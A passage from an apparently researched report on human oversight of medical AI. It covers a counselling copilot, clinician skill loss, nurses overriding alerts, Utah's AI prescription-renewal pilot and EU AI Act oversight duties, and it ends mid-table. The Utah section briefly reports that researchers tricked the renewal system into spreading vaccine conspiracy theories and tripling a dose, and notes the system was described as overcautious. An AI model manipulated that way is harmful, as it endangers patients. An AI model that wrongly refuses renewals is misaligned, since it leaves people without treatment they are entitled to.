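In the survey, 98% of counsellors called the copilot helpful, 80% said it made them more efficient and 79% said it reduced their stress. In interviews, counsellors said it helped them phrase sentences and pointed out things they had missed. One counsellor completely changed their view of a case when the copilot noted the absence of the client's husband. These examples suggest that "interacting with patients" was too broad a task for the ICU panel to accept or reject as a whole. But 90% of interviewees raised concerns about authenticity, and 70% had used the copilot less after clients asked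 whether they were talking to an AI.

The counsellors did exercise judgement, substantially rewriting 27,778 of 94,209 messages. They removed a question from 55% of the rewritten messages and an expression of empathy from 33%, although empathy was the benefit they most often named unprompted in the survey. The other 70% of messages include both drafts they rejected and drafts they sent almost unchanged, so that figure does not show how often counsellors simply approved what the AI wrote.

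### Better skills, or borrowed ones?

In the survey, 70% of counsellors agreed that the copilot had enhanced their counselling skills, while 11 of the 20 interviewees (55%) worried about losing skills. These results are compatible, although Pham and colleagues call them a paradox. Seventeen interviewees described their skills improving, so at least eight reported both improvement and worry. A counsellor can believe that the copilot is teaching them something now and still fear losing skills if they keep relying on it. One worried about being unprepared for a later move to phone calls.

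The survey and the interviews also differed in whom they included and what they covered. The survey included only people who had used the copilot for at least a month. It asked whether they agreed that the copilot had improved their skills, but had no statement about losing skills. The researchers deliberately included interviewees who used the copilot little or not at all, some of whom avoided it to learn the work themselves. The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes, which gave people more time to raise doubts.

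Newer counsellors reported more benefit from the copilot. On a five-point scale, average agreement that it had enhanced their skills fell from 3.90 among those with less than six months' experience to 3.57 among those with more than three years. The trend may be due to chance, because the most experienced group had only seven people. If one of them had answered two points higher, the group's average would have been 3.86.

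If the trend is real, it may be because beginners have more to learn and the drafts, which follow the hotline's training guidelines, can serve as worked examples. Beginners also improve quickly with practice, so they may credit the copilot with progress they would have made anyway. But they did not rate it more highly on everything. Only 45% of the newest counsellors thought it helped them keep clients physically safe, compared with six of the seven most experienced.

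None of these answers shows whether the counsellors became more skilled. Someone who sends better messages with the copilot may feel more capable even if the improvement disappears without it. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers completed a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz on what they had learned, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%. The information scientist Kevin Crowston told Lenharo that people who perform well with AI help are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

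Earlier research at the same hotline found that counsellors with the copilot did better on 23 measures of counselling quality. This is stronger evidence than a survey could give that the tool helps while it is on, but it does not measure how well counsellors perform unaided. The hotline could test that by having counsellors talk to simulated clients without the copilot and having experts score the conversations. This test would need a baseline and a comparison group, as in colonoscopy.

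Pham and colleagues suspect that offering complete drafts puts efficiency ahead of engagement. They suggest that the copilot could instead flag a safety risk or propose a single sentence, or that the hotline could limit how often counsellors use it or in which parts of a conversation. Flagging a risk or proposing a sentence would divide the work within a single message. For example, a counsellor reminded of a missed detail would still have to write the reply. It is unknown whether this would save as much time as complete drafts.

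### How many clinicians worry about losing skill

Lenharo also reports that 70% of US nurses and 77% of US doctors worry about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. The figures come from Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026), for which Ipsos surveyed 152 nurses and 203 doctors from online panels in March 2026. With samples this small, the 7-point gap between the professions could easily be due to chance. Of the 254 patients surveyed, 68% shared the concern.

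Wolters Kluwer sells medical reference tools, including UpToDate, so it has a commercial interest in clinicians wanting to check what chatbots tell them. But a larger survey, the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), also found widespread concern about skill loss. It found that 88% of physicians were at least mildly concerned, which is a low threshold, and that concern was more pronounced among those with less than ten years in practice. Like the counsellors' reports of improvement, both surveys record what people believe about their skills, so neither is evidence that skills are declining.

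### When a nurse disagrees with the software

The hotline's counsellors could choose not to use the copilot, but many nurses do not have that choice. Pearson (2026), in *As AI becomes integral to nursing*, reports a survey by Incredible Health, which runs an online job marketplace. Only 8% of nurses said their employer involved frontline workers when choosing AI tools, and one in five said that tools appeared in their work without notice or explanation.

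Nurses also have less authority to refuse. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, told Scientific American about an elderly woman who arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's AI system flagged her for sepsis, and the protocol called for intravenous fluids. Hart saw that she had a dialysis catheter, which meant that her kidneys were failing and the fluids could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse, who was running the shift, told him to give the fluids anyway, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument ordered a drug that raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

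This is Hart's account, and the hospital declined to discuss the case. If it is accurate, the alert was only advice, but the protocol and chain of command had turned it into an order. Hart prevailed because he was willing to defy a senior colleague and a physician happened to be nearby. A doctor who disagreed with the same alert could have changed the treatment without anyone's help.

Some rules leave staff less room to refuse. Mitchell's hospital, part of the Kaiser Permanente group, requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. Mitchell estimates that about half are false alarms, and says they pull nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente says that it tests its tools rigorously and that decisions remain with the care teams. Both accounts can be true, because a nurse may be free to judge an alert false but still have to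 evaluate it before attending to a patient the nurse considers more urgent.

In 2023, UC Davis Health, also in California, introduced the BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative, used a clause in the union's contract to request a discussion with management before the rollout. Managers said the device could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. Beebe objected that the early signs are slurred speech, poor balance and difficulty waking, none of which the sensor measures. The hospital ran the device alongside its existing monitors for about a year, then dropped it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. The nurses had no veto, but the hospital exercised command by testing the tool before committing to it.

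Staffing software is harder to overrule from the bedside. *AI Comes for Nursing*, a report by Wells and Park (2026) for the AI Now Institute, describes Susan, a fictional composite based on real nurses' experiences. She has to work a shift she asked not to work, because she cannot find anyone able to override the scheduling system. However, some nurses interviewed for *The Double-Edged Sword Effect of AI Application Among Clinical Nurses* said that scheduling software made the division of work more transparent. Even a fair scheduling system needs someone on duty who can change the rota when a nurse's child falls ill.

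### Skills that are hard to measure

A colonoscopy clinic can count the adenomas its doctors find, but there is no equivalent count for noticing that a patient looks wrong or calming someone who is frightened. A hospital could therefore lose these skills without any of its figures changing, and estimates of what a tool saves can easily leave them out. At Mount Sinai in New York, an AI agent called Sofiya now telephones patients before a heart procedure, and the head of the unit says it saved more than 200 nursing hours in five months. A nurse told the city council that nurses still have to check Sofiya's work. Neither statement shows whether patients are as well reassured as before, or whether nurses used to notice problems during those calls.

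Hospitals can, however, measure how well nurses notice a patient's decline. According to Beebe, the BioButton trial showed that nurses recognised the sickest patients' decline much faster than the device did. A hospital could record when a nurse first became worried about a patient, when the software raised an alert and when the patient got worse. If nurses' warnings about similar patients came later each year, the nurses might be losing the skill or no longer have time to look.

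There is more argument than evidence about AI in home care. An opinion piece in American Nurse argues that AI that is usually right makes nurses doubt their own expertise, and that the problem is worse in patients' homes, where so much depends on context. This is plausible, because a home care worker is usually alone. Hart had a physician within earshot. If an app rates a client as low risk but the care worker sees unopened post and yesterday's clothes, the worker may have only a telephone number to call. An agency that wants its workers to stay in command must make sure that someone answers and can act on the worker's concern even when the app shows no problem.

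Family caregivers can often switch off a device without asking anyone, which most nurses can't do with a hospital's software. But a woman who uses a fall sensor to help look after her father probably has no training in using it, no colleagues to consult and no way to test how many falls it misses. She knows better than any nurse what is normal for him, but if she feels reassured enough by the sensor to visit twice a week instead of every day, she may have fewer chances to notice that he has stopped eating, even if she is as observant as ever.

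## Prescription renewals in Utah: AI that acts without a clinician's approval

In January 2026, Utah announced the first state-approved programme in the US in which an AI system takes part in the medical decision to renew a prescription, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). The state plans to let the system, made by Doctronic, send routine renewals to a pharmacy before any doctor has seen them. The state first required doctors to approve every renewal, and they were still doing so in July, so the published results come from a system with a human in the loop.

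### How a renewal works

Utah law normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive such rules so that a company can test a product. It signed the terms for this pilot in October 2025 and published them as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

A patient proves their identity online and photographs the label of their medicine. The system checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. The patient then answers questions about side effects, allergies, other medicines, new illnesses and whether the drug is working. If the system determines that a renewal is appropriate, it can order 30, 60 or 90 days' supply, but it is not allowed to start a new drug or change a treatment. Medical Economics (2026) reported a fee of $4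 per renewal, partly to cover identity checks, although Doctronic had promised in its proposal to the state that those checks would be free.

The signed list has 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma, and excludes controlled substances. The system must pass a case to a doctor if Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, if the patient's information conflicts, or if the drug may be causing complications. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can refer any renewal to one of Doctronic's doctors.

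The agreement reduces doctors' involvement in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the AI has issued it |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

The state later tightened the first step, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions of its own before the office will consider moving it to phase 2. Under the original rule, 250 patients taking mostly blood-pressure tablets could have made the AI eligible to renew blood thinners too.

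Even 250 prescriptions per group are too few to reveal rare errors. If one renewal in 1,000 were dangerous, doctors reviewing 250 would have a 78% chance of seeing none. Sampling can also miss rare errors. If the system later issued 10,000 renewals a month and ten were dangerous, a 5% sample would miss all ten about 60% of the time.

### Who answers for a mistake

Every renewal carries a licensed doctor's name, even if that doctor has never seen it. The state says in its published answers that the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched". But under the signed agreement, the licensing division will not discipline a doctor merely for being named as the prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised, if the doctor had no direct contact with the patient. That is fair to a doctor who made no decision, but it also means the name on the prescription does not show who made the decision.

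Patients keep their right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) called for removing the malpractice waiver and exempting renewals from the cap. Companies in the programme must now either insure against AI-related malpractice claims or set aside their own money for them. Courts have not settled how to divide the blame. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that this is mostly because nobody has asked them to yet.

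Utah can end its agreement with Doctronic at any time and for any reason. The agreement requires the company to report harm but has no automatic pause. In the state's newer pilots, in which AI starts a treatment, a severe adverse event triggers an immediate return to full review by doctors.

### Objections and early results

Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that in March 2026, security researchers said they had tricked the system behind the renewal service into spreading vaccine conspiracy theories and tripling a patient's prescription. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy replied in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that the pilot's safeguards blocked controlled substances and made harm to typical users much less likely. Safeguards for typical users are less reassuring about someone who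 deliberately misleads the system to get more of a drug.

Doctors' groups objected to the plan itself. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused the next day because doctors were still reviewing every renewal (Utah Division of Professional Licensing, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answered the objection for phase 1, but the board was worried about phase 2, when the AI would begin authorising renewals independently.

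After about three months, the AI office reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had analysed the cases where its system and the doctors disagreed, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate" risk. The office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Later slides for the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, describe the system as generally overcautious and say that doctors agreed with it as often as they agreed with each other. The slides give no figures. If the doctors saw the AI's recommendation before deciding, anchoring may have inflated the agreement.

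State officials had earlier cited more than 99% agreement between Doctronic's AI and doctors. That figure appears to come from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, described in the company's proposal, in which treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and the visits were not renewals. As with all-clears in breast screening, a high overall figure would be weak evidence even for renewals, because a system that approved everything would score 99% if doctors refused only one request in 100. It is more useful to know how often the AI and doctors agree on approvals and on refusals, which the agreement requires Doctronic to report separately.

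### What the AI cannot see

The May memorandum discussed whether Doctronic should be required to have access to a patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows which drugs pharmacies have dispensed, but it may not show that a hospital has stopped a drug, that the patient's kidneys are failing or that she is pregnant. The AI office nevertheless recommended only that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and ask patients who declined for their reasons.

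One of its reasons was that the list already left out the drugs for which a full record matters most. This is not convincing, because the list includes the diabetes drug metformin and several statins. The memorandum's own examples of useful test results include kidney tests for people taking metformin and liver tests for people taking statins.

The office's comparison with ordinary care was a better argument. Doctors covering for a colleague often work through a queue of renewal requests without looking closely at each patient's recent results. Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill, usually for 30 days, without the prescriber's authorisation. But the office conceded that a pharmacist also talks to the patient face to face and may remember them, which a text conversation with an AI cannot reproduce.

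The office also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Before renewing certain blood thinners, for example, the AI would have to ask about bleeding, and the patient would need current lab results and a doctor's visit after about 90 days. The state has since removed flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets.

### Is anyone in command?

If the pilot reaches its later phases, no one will be in the loop for a routine renewal, but doctors will be on the loop, checking some or all of the decisions afterwards. The state could still be in command, as Muller and the EU's expert group meant it, because it chose the task, limited the drugs, changed the terms after criticism and can withdraw its permission. Patients can also decide not to use the service.

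States routinely decide who may prescribe. Utah has extended prescribing to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and others, and no official approves each of their prescriptions. Zach Boyd, who directs the AI office, said his department "draws and redraws those lines all the time" (Fierce Healthcare's *Utah tests AI for routine medication refills through regulatory relief program*). On this view, the state is supervising AI as a new kind of prescriber, much as it supervises the others.

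The opposing argument is that this makes the term meaningless, because no clinician holds the authority. The medical board only advises. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the board's head, Alan Smith, said he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. In July, the five-member board overseeing the programme included no doctors. The agreement also gives no role to the doctor who wrote the original prescription, who may know why a patient needs closer monitoring. Almost any licensed product would count as human-in-command if all it took was a contract that an official can cancel.

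The state has command over whether Utah uses the system and for which drugs. It has much less command over whether the system is right for a particular patient, which the 2019 definition also covers. A patient or pharmacist can call in a doctor, but only if something makes them suspicious. A patient who doesn't know that two drugs interact has no reason to ask. The doctors who review renewals afterwards may notice the interaction, but by then the patient may have taken the tablets.

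Giving clinicians a share of the state's authority would narrow this gap. For instance, the state could let the medical board stop automatic renewals of a drug until someone had investigated a concern. The state has taken a step in this direction by meeting regularly with a working group of the board to discuss new proposals, but it is still only consulting the board.

Command also depends on whether the state keeps to its limits. Mello warned that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use than anyone intended. The Doctronic agreement bars new prescriptions, but by October 2026 the state had authorised another company, Nolla Health, to test AI-issued first prescriptions for acne (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that this was one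 of three new pilots that could eventually run without human review. The state may have good reasons for the expansion, since Nolla's system offers only topical treatments to adults without severe acne. But because the state can change its limits, patients can't tell from them what AI will be allowed to do next year.

Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones. She was discussing Nolla, but her point also applies to Doctronic, whose executives would not say whether they had sought permission from the US Food and Drug Administration.

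### Where there is no clinician to ask

The case for letting AI act alone is strongest where the alternative is no care. In remote parts of Nigeria where no medical expert is available, an application called Ubenwa detects birth asphyxia, a lack of oxygen in newborn babies. In parts of India, software checks for malaria because specialist microscopists are scarce. Requiring an expert to approve each result is impractical in such places, because the AI is used to make up for the shortage of experts.

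Governments could instead base regulation on the human right to science, which includes everyone's right to benefit from scientific progress. They would have to remove rules that block access without good reason, certify and regulate medical AI before people used it, and provide remedies for harm. Humans would still oversee the AI, but through public institutions rather than a clinician at each appointment. Poor or rural patients would not have to accept unsafe care in exchange for access, because the right to health requires both safety and access.

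A weakness of this approach is that a country short of doctors may also be short of people who can test medical software. Certification in another country would only partly make up for that, because a system that works well in a city hospital may fail on patients with different illnesses or incomplete records. Someone would also have to keep checking the results after approval.

Utah has a shortage too, but a less extreme one. The state's memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Yet Doctronic told the state that it had more than 100 doctors in Utah offering video visits for $39, so for many patients the obstacle may be price rather than an absence of doctors. The AI can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, so it can't help someone who has never been able to see one. Giving pharmacists more authority to renew prescriptions might help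 some of the same patients while keeping a person involved.

Another risk is that people with the least access to care will get the least human judgement. Patients without a regular doctor are more likely to use the AI, less likely to have recent records for it to consult, and lack someone who might notice rising blood pressure or a new illness. Renewing their tablets through the AI may also remove their main reason to see a clinician. The pilot requires an appointment after a limited number of renewals, but this helps only patients who can get one.

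This risk justifies reporting results separately for patients without a regular doctor and giving them priority for free appointments, but not refusing the service to people who would otherwise run out of medicine. The state will also find it harder to end the pilot if the AI becomes the only source of renewals for patients without a regular doctor, because they would be left without treatment.

### What would show that it is safe

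Three outcomes matter most:

- **Missed interactions.** Independent pharmacists could check a random sample of renewals against everything the patient takes, including painkillers bought without a prescription, which pharmacy records may not show.
- **Inappropriate renewals.** Reviewers with full medical records could count drugs that another doctor had stopped, doses that were no longer safe and conditions that needed an examination. They should decide before seeing the AI's answer. They should also count wrongful refusals, because an overcautious system can leave people without treatment.
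- **Delays.** The useful measure is how many days patients go without their medicine, including those whom the AI refuses or sends to a doctor. Doctronic's planned measure, the time from a request to its transmission to the pharmacy, would leave out patients who never get that far.

Each needs to be compared with ordinary care, which also involves mistakes and delays. The AI office acknowledges that people who choose the service may differ from those who don't. Offering it to a randomly chosen half of eligible patients, and following everyone in both halves, would deal with that problem.

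Such a trial would have to be much larger than the pilot's first phases. Suppose 2% of ordinary renewals are inappropriate and the state wants to detect a rise to 3%. It would then need about 3,800 renewals in each group, by the formula used earlier for colonoscopy. Serious harm is rarer, so detecting an increase in hospital admissions or deaths would take many more renewals.

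## Giving clinicians real authority: EU law and a proposal for hospitals

Utah plans to take doctors out of routine prescription renewals, but most rules for clinical AI still rely on a clinician to review the output and catch the mistakes. In a 2026 commentary in npj Digital Medicine, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen argue that involving a clinician does not amount to meaningful oversight. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*, a summary from the US health system that worked on the commentary with Erasmus MC in the Netherlands, lists four things clinicians need before their judgement can protect patients:

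1. knowledge of the system
2. time to assess its outputs
3. authority to challenge its recommendations
4. a practical ability to intervene

The authority to intervene is easy to confuse with the ability to do so. A doctor may have the right to reject an order for antibiotics but no way to cancel it once the software has sent it to the pharmacy. A nurse may be able to switch the software off but have a manager who forbids it.

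Meeting all four conditions may not be enough. The doctors in the planted-error trial had training, time and complete freedom to ignore the chatbot, and wrong advice still lowered their scores.

### From purchase to withdrawal

Van de Sande and colleagues want hospitals to build the four conditions into procurement, deployment, monitoring and decommissioning, instead of relying on individuals to stay vigilant for oversight to work.

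Before buying a tool, a hospital can ask the supplier for error rates by type of patient. It can refuse a product that nobody on the ward can switch off. It can also time a few clinicians as they check a sample of outputs, to learn how many staff the tool will need.

When the hospital deploys the tool, it can use those timings to set rotas. It also has to train staff and write down who may overrule the tool, who may stop it, and who settles disagreements between a nurse and a senior colleague about an alert.

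Monitoring should cover clinicians' working conditions as well as the software's accuracy. Clinicians' knowledge of a tool goes out of date when the supplier updates it, and they have less time for each output if patient numbers grow and staffing doesn't.

A hospital can withdraw a tool safely only if its staff can do the work without it. It also helps to decide in advance what would trigger withdrawal, such as a certain number of missed cases, because a hospital that has paid for a tool and reorganised its staff around it will be reluctant to conclude that adopting it was a mistake.

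### What Article 14 requires of the supplier

The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, turns some of this into law. Article 14 covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes many medical devices. The article mainly binds the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026.

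Article 14(1) of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the instructions tell doctors to check every suggestion, accepting one without reading it would arguably be such misuse.

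Paragraph 3 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. The provider can build oversight measures into the product, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both, so it is the first to decide what oversight of its own product involves.

Paragraph 4 is the core of the article. The provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

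- (a) understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance
- (b) remain aware of automation bias
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- (e) intervene in its operation, or halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar

Point (b) is the weakest of these because it requires only awareness. A supplier could argue that an on-screen warning satisfies it, even if the warning doesn't change what doctors do.

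Point (d) closely follows the 2019 definition of human-in-command. AESIA (2025), a non-binding guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervisory agency, also presents human command as one way to carry out oversight. But point (d) gives clinicians command only over individual cases. Article 14 gives them no say in whether the hospital buys the tool or where it sets the alert threshold.

Paragraph 5 requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but only for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The Act does not require a second reader for a medical scan.

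### What Article 26 requires of the hospital

A hospital that uses a high-risk system is its deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must:

- follow the provider's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support"
- monitor the system, and suspend it and alert the provider and the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions
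- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, where they control them
- tell affected staff and their representatives before introducing the system at work

The duty to suspend is the strongest of these because it requires the hospital to stop using a dangerous tool, as well as allowing the clinician to do so. But it applies only once the hospital has a reason for concern, and a hospital that monitors its tools poorly will rarely find one.

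A hospital could meet its duty to inform staff and still choose its tools without consulting any nurses.

### Which tools count as high-risk, and from when

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, an AI system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that is covered by certain EU safety laws and needs an independent assessment before sale. These laws include those on medical devices.

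MDCG (2025), a set of answers endorsed by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, applies this rule to each class of device. AI devices in classes IIa, IIb and III are high-risk, but most devices in class I, the lowest-risk class, are not, nor are devices that hospitals make for their own use. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually falls into class IIa or above, so Article 14 should cover most commercial products that read mammograms, mark polyps or warn of sepsis.

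It would not cover a sepsis score that a hospital built for itself, or a general-purpose chatbot like the one the Lahore doctors used, unless the maker intended it for medical use. In *Clinician in the loop* (The BMJ, 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that hospitals often develop their own emergency-department risk scores without regulation, and that generative AI in primary care is often general-purpose and unregulated too. Clinicians may therefore have the weakest legal backing when they use tools that no outside body has checked.

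Annex III of the Act lists other systems that are high-risk because of their purpose, including those that triage emergency patients.

None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14* gives the new dates:

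| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Those listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Medical devices and other regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 26 follows the same timetable. According to a European Parliament summary, the delay is meant to allow time for the necessary standards and support measures.

The duties could also narrow before they apply. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows a new power to limit some requirements, including Article 14, for products whose own safety laws protect people at least as well. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where this applies. The power does not cover Article 26, so a supplier's oversight duties might narrow while the hospital's stayed the same.

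A separate reform of the medical device laws may go further. The Commission's proposal would make those laws the main framework for AI devices, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026). Germany's TÜV-Verband, an association of testing and inspection bodies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the AI Act could stop applying to medical devices altogether. Its members earn money from testing products, so they have an interest in the outcome.

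The Omnibus also weakened a duty that already applied to all AI, including chatbots. Hospitals previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they now have to take measures to support the development of that understanding.

### What the law leaves out

The table compares the two articles with the four conditions.

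| Condition | Article 14: the supplier | Article 26: the hospital | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Must make the system's limits and output understandable | Must choose competent, trained overseers | Any test of whether they can spot the system's errors |
| Time | No explicit duty | Must give "necessary support", but organises its own resources | A minimum review time or maximum workload |
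| Authority | Must make it possible to disregard or override the output | Must choose overseers who have authority | Protection for a clinician who overrules the system in good faith |
| Ability to intervene | Must provide a way to stop the system safely | Must suspend a system that presents a risk | A duty to keep enough skilled staff to work without it |

The most serious omission is time for oversight. A regulator could decide that a radiologist with no time to look at a scan cannot oversee the software "effectively", or that "necessary support" includes enough colleagues. A supplier could also state a maximum workload in its instructions, which the hospital would then have to follow. But neither article requires the supplier to set one, and Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own resources when it carries out the supplier's oversight measures.

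### An invented example: 60 scans in 90 minutes

Suppose a radiologist has 90 minutes to review 60 scans that an AI has flagged as suspicious, or 90 seconds each. Twenty of the flags are wrong. The radiologist has had the training, full authority to overrule any flag, and a button that stops the software.

A radiologist needs one minute to accept a flag and four to overrule one, because overruling means comparing earlier scans and writing down why the patient needs no further tests. Even if the radiologist recognises every wrong flag at once, accepting the 40 right flags takes 40 minutes and overruling the 20 wrong ones takes 80, a total of two hours.

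In general, the number of flags a clinician has time to overrule is

maximum overrides = (*T* − *Na*) / (*o* − *a*)

where *T* is the time available, *N* the number of flags, *a* the time to accept one and *o* the time to overrule one. Here that is (90 − 60) / (4 − 1), or 10. The radiologist has the authority to overrule all 20 wrong flags and the time to overrule 10. The other 10 patients have needless tests, or the radiologist works half an hour of unpaid overtime.

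If a colleague calls in sick and the list doubles to 120 scans, each scan gets 45 seconds, which is not enough time even to accept every flag. The stop button doesn't help either, because if the software picked the original 60 scans out of 300, stopping it would leave the radiologist with all 300 to read.

The hospital could fix this by adding 30 minutes of reading time. It could also simplify the paperwork so that overruling a flag takes two and a half minutes, which would bring the total down to 90 minutes. Raising the software's threshold would produce fewer flags, but the software might miss more disease. The radiologist can't make any of these changes alone.

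The example is also favourable to the hospital, because in it time pressure limits only what the radiologist can write down. In practice, a radiologist with 90 seconds per scan will probably recognise fewer of the wrong flags too.

### Does clinician oversight just shift the blame?

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a "clinician in the loop" moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors, who cannot reliably ensure it. In their example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid lump on ultrasound to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer.

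Accepting the AI's verdict could lead to unnecessary and perhaps harmful treatment. To overrule it, the doctor has to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not taking a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the doctor may be liable for delaying the diagnosis. A needless biopsy is much easier to defend, so the doctor has a personal reason to accept the verdict even when confident that the AI is wrong.

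The European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's privacy watchdog, describes the same fear in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). One of several flawed assumptions about oversight that it lists is that human operators have real authority. Operators may hesitate to overrule a system because they worry about the consequences if it later proves right, or because they feel unqualified to challenge it.

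The paper gives the example of the UK exams regulator, which used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. A hospital's AI committee could be equally powerless if it can only comment on tools that managers have already bought.

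The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) says AI is turning clinicians from decision-makers into reviewers who serve as the "final filter" for the AI's mistakes. It adds that people are not consistently good at this, especially when they are busy. AHRQ also notes the irony that hospitals often introduce AI to reduce clinicians' mental workload, but clinicians may have to review its output less carefully to get that benefit. In the invented example, the software would save the most time if the radiologist accepted everything.

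Other critics doubt that an individual reviewer could do the job even with plenty of time. In the Lancet viewpoint *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call human-in-the-loop oversight "symbolic reassurance", partly because a single reviewer may not detect harms to particular groups of patients. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, writes in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that regulators, accreditation laboratories and hospitals can each do part of the work, but much of it falls to the individual clinician. He wants policymakers to rely less on that clinician, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026).

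These criticisms are convincing when a hospital's only safeguard is a named reviewer, but weaker when the hospital also supports that reviewer. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, recommends structured procedures for overriding AI and says overseers need both the authority and the technical means to adapt a system or switch it off. In the thyroid case, a hospital could have a written rule that a doctor who disagrees with the AI may ask a colleague for a quick second opinion or repeat the ultrasound in a few months. It could also commit to supporting any doctor who follows the rule. The doctor would still be responsible for examining the patient properly, but would no longer bear all the risk of disagreeing.

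Liability can follow the same division. *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, a paper on AI in diabetes care, suggests that hospitals may share liability if they deploy untested tools or fail to train their staff, and that developers may be liable for flawed systems. The paper adds that doctors and patients still need guidance on how to divide responsibility fairly.

There is some evidence that clinicians overrule AI when their institution makes it practical. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, radiologists often overruled the software's highest risk ratings. They had fewer readings to do and could take difficult cases to a consensus meeting, though the trial did not test whether these arrangements led them to overrule the software.

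As a precaution, the EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions by itself. A hospital would then ask how many patients would be harmed if nobody caught any of the tool's mistakes. If that number is unacceptable, the hospital should not rely mainly on a reviewer's signature to prevent the harm.

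### What a hospital can audit

A hospital can check whether its clinicians' authority is real by collecting four kinds of data:

- how often clinicians override the tool
- how often those overrides were right
- how long clinicians spend on each output
- whether anyone has ever switched the tool off, and what happened next

The override rate is the easiest measure to collect and also the easiest to misread. Suppose two hospitals use AI tools that give yes-or-no answers, and clinicians at each hospital override 5% of those answers.

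| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong AI answers | 50 | 150 |
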